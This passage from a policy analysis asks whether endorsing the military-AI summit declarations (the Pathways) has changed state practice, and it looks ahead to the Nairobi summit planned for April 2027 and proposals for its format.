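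The nearest thing to evidence is Afina's summary of the 2025 regional consultations, where officials described their national policies and looked back on the first two summits. These are officials' own accounts, and they don't separate the effect of endorsing from the effect of attending. The difference is important in Africa, where only four states have endorsed the Pathways. Representatives of 17 African countries took part in the consultations, according to Kenya's Ministry of Defence (*KENYA TO HOST GLOBAL MILITARY AI SUMMIT IN 2027*), so at least 13 of those countries took part without endorsing the Pathways.

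Kenya, an endorser, is building up its institutions. Its defence forces have a centre of excellence for AI and cyber security and are developing governance frameworks for new technologies. The ministry presents this work as part of a national effort, alongside the country's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, and does not attribute it to any of the declarations. Kenya might well have done the same without endorsing them.

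Endorsing summit declarations hasn't settled the question of safeguards in the United Kingdom. The country has endorsed all three, yet Cole and Wilkinson still see a need for mandatory testing and more openness about how it deploys AI. They warn that without these, rapid investment could undermine the security it is supposed to provide. Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 it gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train military systems on battlefield data.

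This criticism doesn't prove that Britain has ignored the Pathways, because the endorsers agreed to "promote" robust testing, which a government can do without making tests compulsory. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states keep the decisive say over how they carry out non-binding commitments on AI, even where companies and campaigners join the discussions. This makes a broken promise hard to identify, since the government that made it also decides what would fulfil it.

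Some non-endorsers did not need the Pathways to develop comparable rules. The Pentagon's policies on autonomy and AI ethics are older than the summits, and India is working on its own framework for trustworthy defence AI. Written rules may have little effect on operations, as the allegations about the school in Iran suggest, but that applies equally to endorsers.

Neither RSIS nor Horowitz and Kahn cite a study that isolates an effect of endorsement, and such a study may well not exist. It would be difficult to do because governments that already have a policy on military AI find it easier to endorse, so endorsers could look more careful than other states even if the declarations changed nothing. Researchers would need to follow the same governments before and after they endorsed, and compare them with similar states that attended the summits but did not endorse. The declarations also require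 no reports, so much of the information would have to come from defence ministries that prefer to keep it secret.

The Pathways text encourages each state to name a national focal point. A researcher could fairly easily count how many endorsers have done so since February 2026, but the count would not show whether those focal points can delay an unsafe system.

### What is at stake in Nairobi?

The fourth summit will take place in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027. Kenya originally announced 7 and 8 April, but Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026) and the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security* gave the later dates in October 2026. The A Coruña summit had ended with no sign of a successor, so the announcement of a fourth was a relief to the governments that support the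 series.

Kenya wants the summit to focus on putting principles into practice. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, listed "capacity building, institutional readiness, international cooperation" and closer work with industry among the aims (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*). The defence ministry also expects discussions on frameworks for public-private partnerships in military technology. Neither Thigo nor the ministry says in these statements whether Kenya will offer another document for endorsement.

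Harjani thinks the summit should stop treating a document as its main goal, and he suggests three other kinds of work:

- **Working groups** would write guidelines on specific issues. He takes the idea from the Political Declaration.
- **A permanent forum with industry** would discuss AI safety and norms of responsible behaviour with companies, which often have no seat in talks between governments.
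- **Larger regional consultations** would help more states build capacity, with regional organisations taking a more substantial part.

The forum with industry has the best chance of making up for the absence of the major powers. UNIDIR points out that companies' decisions about design, data and testing directly affect how reliable military systems are. American companies could attend even if their government sent only a small delegation. But a company is unlikely to accept conditions that its largest military customer rejects, so the forum would probably influence the products middle powers buy more than those the Pentagon orders.

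Working groups could produce more useful guidance than another short declaration, but they need staff. In February, Harjani and Liu attributed the lack of a permanent dialogue and an expert network in the Pathways to the resources that new platforms require. Regional consultations would suit small ministries better but would do little about rivalry between the largest powers.

Dropping the document would also have drawbacks. Without a list of endorsers, outsiders would lose the barometer that RSIS describes, and governments could attend without taking a public position. Harjani also argues that the summit declarations have identified specific areas of consensus, which the UN's report and informal exchanges had not yet done by July 2026. A summit without a text could lose that advantage, especially if the UN's planned "structured dialogue" on military AI starts to produce agreements. Kenya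 could avoid the problem by publishing guidelines from the working groups and letting states endorse them later, once their ministries have had time to read them.

Kenya does not appear to have published a list of invited states. Capital FM mentions only broad categories, such as governments, defence institutions, technology companies, researchers and civil society. Horowitz and Kahn expect that the United States and China "will always be invited", but neither government seems to have said whether it will attend. It is unclear whether Kenya will invite Russia. Kenya is unlikely to decide the guest list alone, since it held a preparatory event at the UN in October 2026 with South Korea and the Netherlands, which founded the summit series.
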